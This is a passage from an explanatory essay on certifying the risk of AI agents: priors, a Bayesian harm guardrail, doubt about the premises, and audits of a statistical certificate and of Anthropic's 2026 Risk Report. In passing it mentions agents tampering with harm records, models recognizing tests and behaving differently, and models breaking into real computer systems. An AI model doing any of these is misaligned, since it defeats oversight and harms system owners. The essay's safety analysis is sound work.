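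Applying the method to the grid shows how much a prior can contribute. Suppose the managers are 99% sure, before reading the record, that the operators' risk per decision is below 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 clean decisions, the worst-case chance that the next one is catastrophic is about 1.04 in 100,000, which looks far better than 3 in 10,000. But if they had been 99% sure that the risk was below 1 in a million, the same record would have given about 1.4 in a million. The clean record removes most of the effect of their 1% doubt, so the result depends mainly on the bound they assumed before reading it.

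Bishop and colleagues point out that no amount of clean operation can take the claim below that starting number, y, unless the expert adds to the stated belief. The expert could, for example, add some probability that the system has no faults at all, and then a long enough clean record can push the claim as low as anyone likes. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could more comfortably defend a belief in faultlessness for a simple, carefully verified program than a tiny failure rate for a complicated one. That belief would be harder to defend for human operators. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, extends this kind of reasoning to evidence from the development process and from formal proofs, and acknowledges that using partial priors makes the results conservative.

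These methods also need tests that represent real use and a perfect judge of whether each test failed, so they still depend on the assumptions about the draws and about recognizable harm.

### A guardrail made of theories

One could bound the harm from each action just before an agent takes it, instead of certifying the agent's whole behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a *guardrail* that does this. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee rejects every action whose risk any member puts at or above a set limit, the true risk of any action it allows is below that limit.

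The members' theories aren't equally credible, so the guardrail gives each a weight and updates the weights on the data. It selects which theories to keep using the asking imitator's rule, and a smaller α keeps more of them. If the true theory starts with weight w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops it. As long as the true theory is kept, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

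This bound doesn't require independent data, which is an advantage over the grid's certificate. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

Both bounds require the true theory to start with a positive weight. The assumption about short descriptions reappears here in another form. If a theory that takes k bits to describe starts with weight 2^(−k), and the true one takes 100 bits, then 95% confidence requires an α below about 4 × 10^-32. The guardrail must then take into account extremely implausible theories, some of which will probably predict harm from almost any action.

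A small simulation showed the same trade-off. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with random rewards, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence required an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

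The guardrail also needs a notion of harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language rather than as a precise rule, and that some process supplies data about it. They leave building that process to future work. This part of the design is delicate because a theory of when harm *happens* and a theory of when harm *gets recorded* make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If the recording ever fails, the data will favour the theory about the records. An agent could still avoid a first act of tampering with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm and remains among the theories kept.

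### Doubting the premises

Suppose the managers have found a convincing set of assumptions, and under them the agent's lifetime risk is one in a billion. They should not conclude that the risk *is* one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A now stand for the event that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues start from a basic rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

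The certificate supplies only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. If the managers think there is a 1% chance that some premise is false, the second term can be as large as 1%, which is ten million times the certified figure. The term may be much smaller, because a false premise doesn't make a catastrophe certain. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, which is still a thousand times the reported risk.

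Uncertainty about the argument could just as well lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but it will almost always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any figure for the risk under a flawed argument is higher than that.

A 1% chance of a flaw may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a wrong model. Its designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

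Their most instructive case is a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One of its key arguments took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but the people who switched on the accelerator didn't know that.

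The grid's certificate requires all five premises to hold, so the doubts about them add up. If the managers are 99% sure of each premise, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%, and a certified lifetime risk of 1% then allows an overall risk of nearly 6%. Collecting more decisions would not lower that much further. Suppose instead that the total doubt is 1% and that a false premise would lead to a catastrophe one time in ten. Lowering the certified risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion would then reduce the overall risk only from about 0.11% to 0.10%.

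Independent arguments, by contrast, reduce the chance of error. If two arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise a later report on the Large Hadron Collider for layering its arguments, so that if the theory behind one is false, another still gives reason to think the danger from black holes is limited. The company could likewise combine its record with a physical interlock. A second statistical analysis of the same log would add much less, because an incomplete log would undermine both analyses.

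### An audit of two documents from 2026

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems that regulators classify as high-risk. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. The developer would then test whether the system meets that target, without needing access to its internal workings. Separating these steps is a good idea because statisticians shouldn't be the ones to decide how much risk to accept.

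The example is a car's emergency braking system, with a target of one failure in a billion hours. The developer takes images that the system classifies correctly and adds random disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. For each image, the developer records the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong answer under each disturbance, and checks whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do, the curve gives the probability that a disturbance will cause a wrong classification. The developer then averages these probabilities over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error.

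Some of the grid's five assumptions are easy to find here. The images have to be a random sample of what the car will meet, and the authority has to know how often each kind of disturbance occurs on the road, which amounts to assuming no distribution shift. Recognizing a failure is easy because the developer has defined it in advance as the system failing to see a pedestrian. The horizon also requires an assumption, because the target is per hour while the tests measure a probability per image. Someone has to decide how many images in an hour could lead to a crash.

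The one-in-a-billion figure needs more than these assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that low at 99% confidence requires over two quintillion images, even if the estimated failure probability is zero for every image. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion. The bell curve can produce tiny probabilities for single images from far fewer disturbances, but a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre, where a sample of ordinary size contains no observations. The developer has to assume that the curve keeps its shape there. Levy and Perl report that, in a check on text, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true failure rate. That is impressive for a rate of about 5%, but the error is more than a million times the braking target.

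Levy and Perl list most of these conditions themselves. They warn that the certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs or "black swan" events, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified. Their braking example is a test design and reports no results. But they also describe the certificate as a "definitive" upper bound on the true failure rate, and a regulator who read only that description would be badly misled.

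The other document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers AI models already in use. It argues that Anthropic's Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The report is unusually easy to audit because it states its premises as numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, a judgement based partly on experience with earlier models. A third is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

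Accepting the claim about threat modeling means assuming that the listed routes to disaster include all the important ones, which leaves out the catch-all hypothesis. Experience with earlier models supports a conclusion about a new one only if they behave similarly, and the report itself lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also lists that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests may be a poor sample of behaviour in use.

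We also can't assume that harm will be recognized. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for models that had broken into real computer systems missed the transcripts containing a fourth case.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

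A limit on capability is a useful premise because, like the grid's interlock, it doesn't depend on the record of good behaviour and it covers disasters that nobody has listed. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether anyone would have recognized its bad intentions. But the premise may not stay true, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that section of the report.

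Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. A certificate that assumes a model's capabilities are limited therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to recheck that assumption before each more capable model is deployed.
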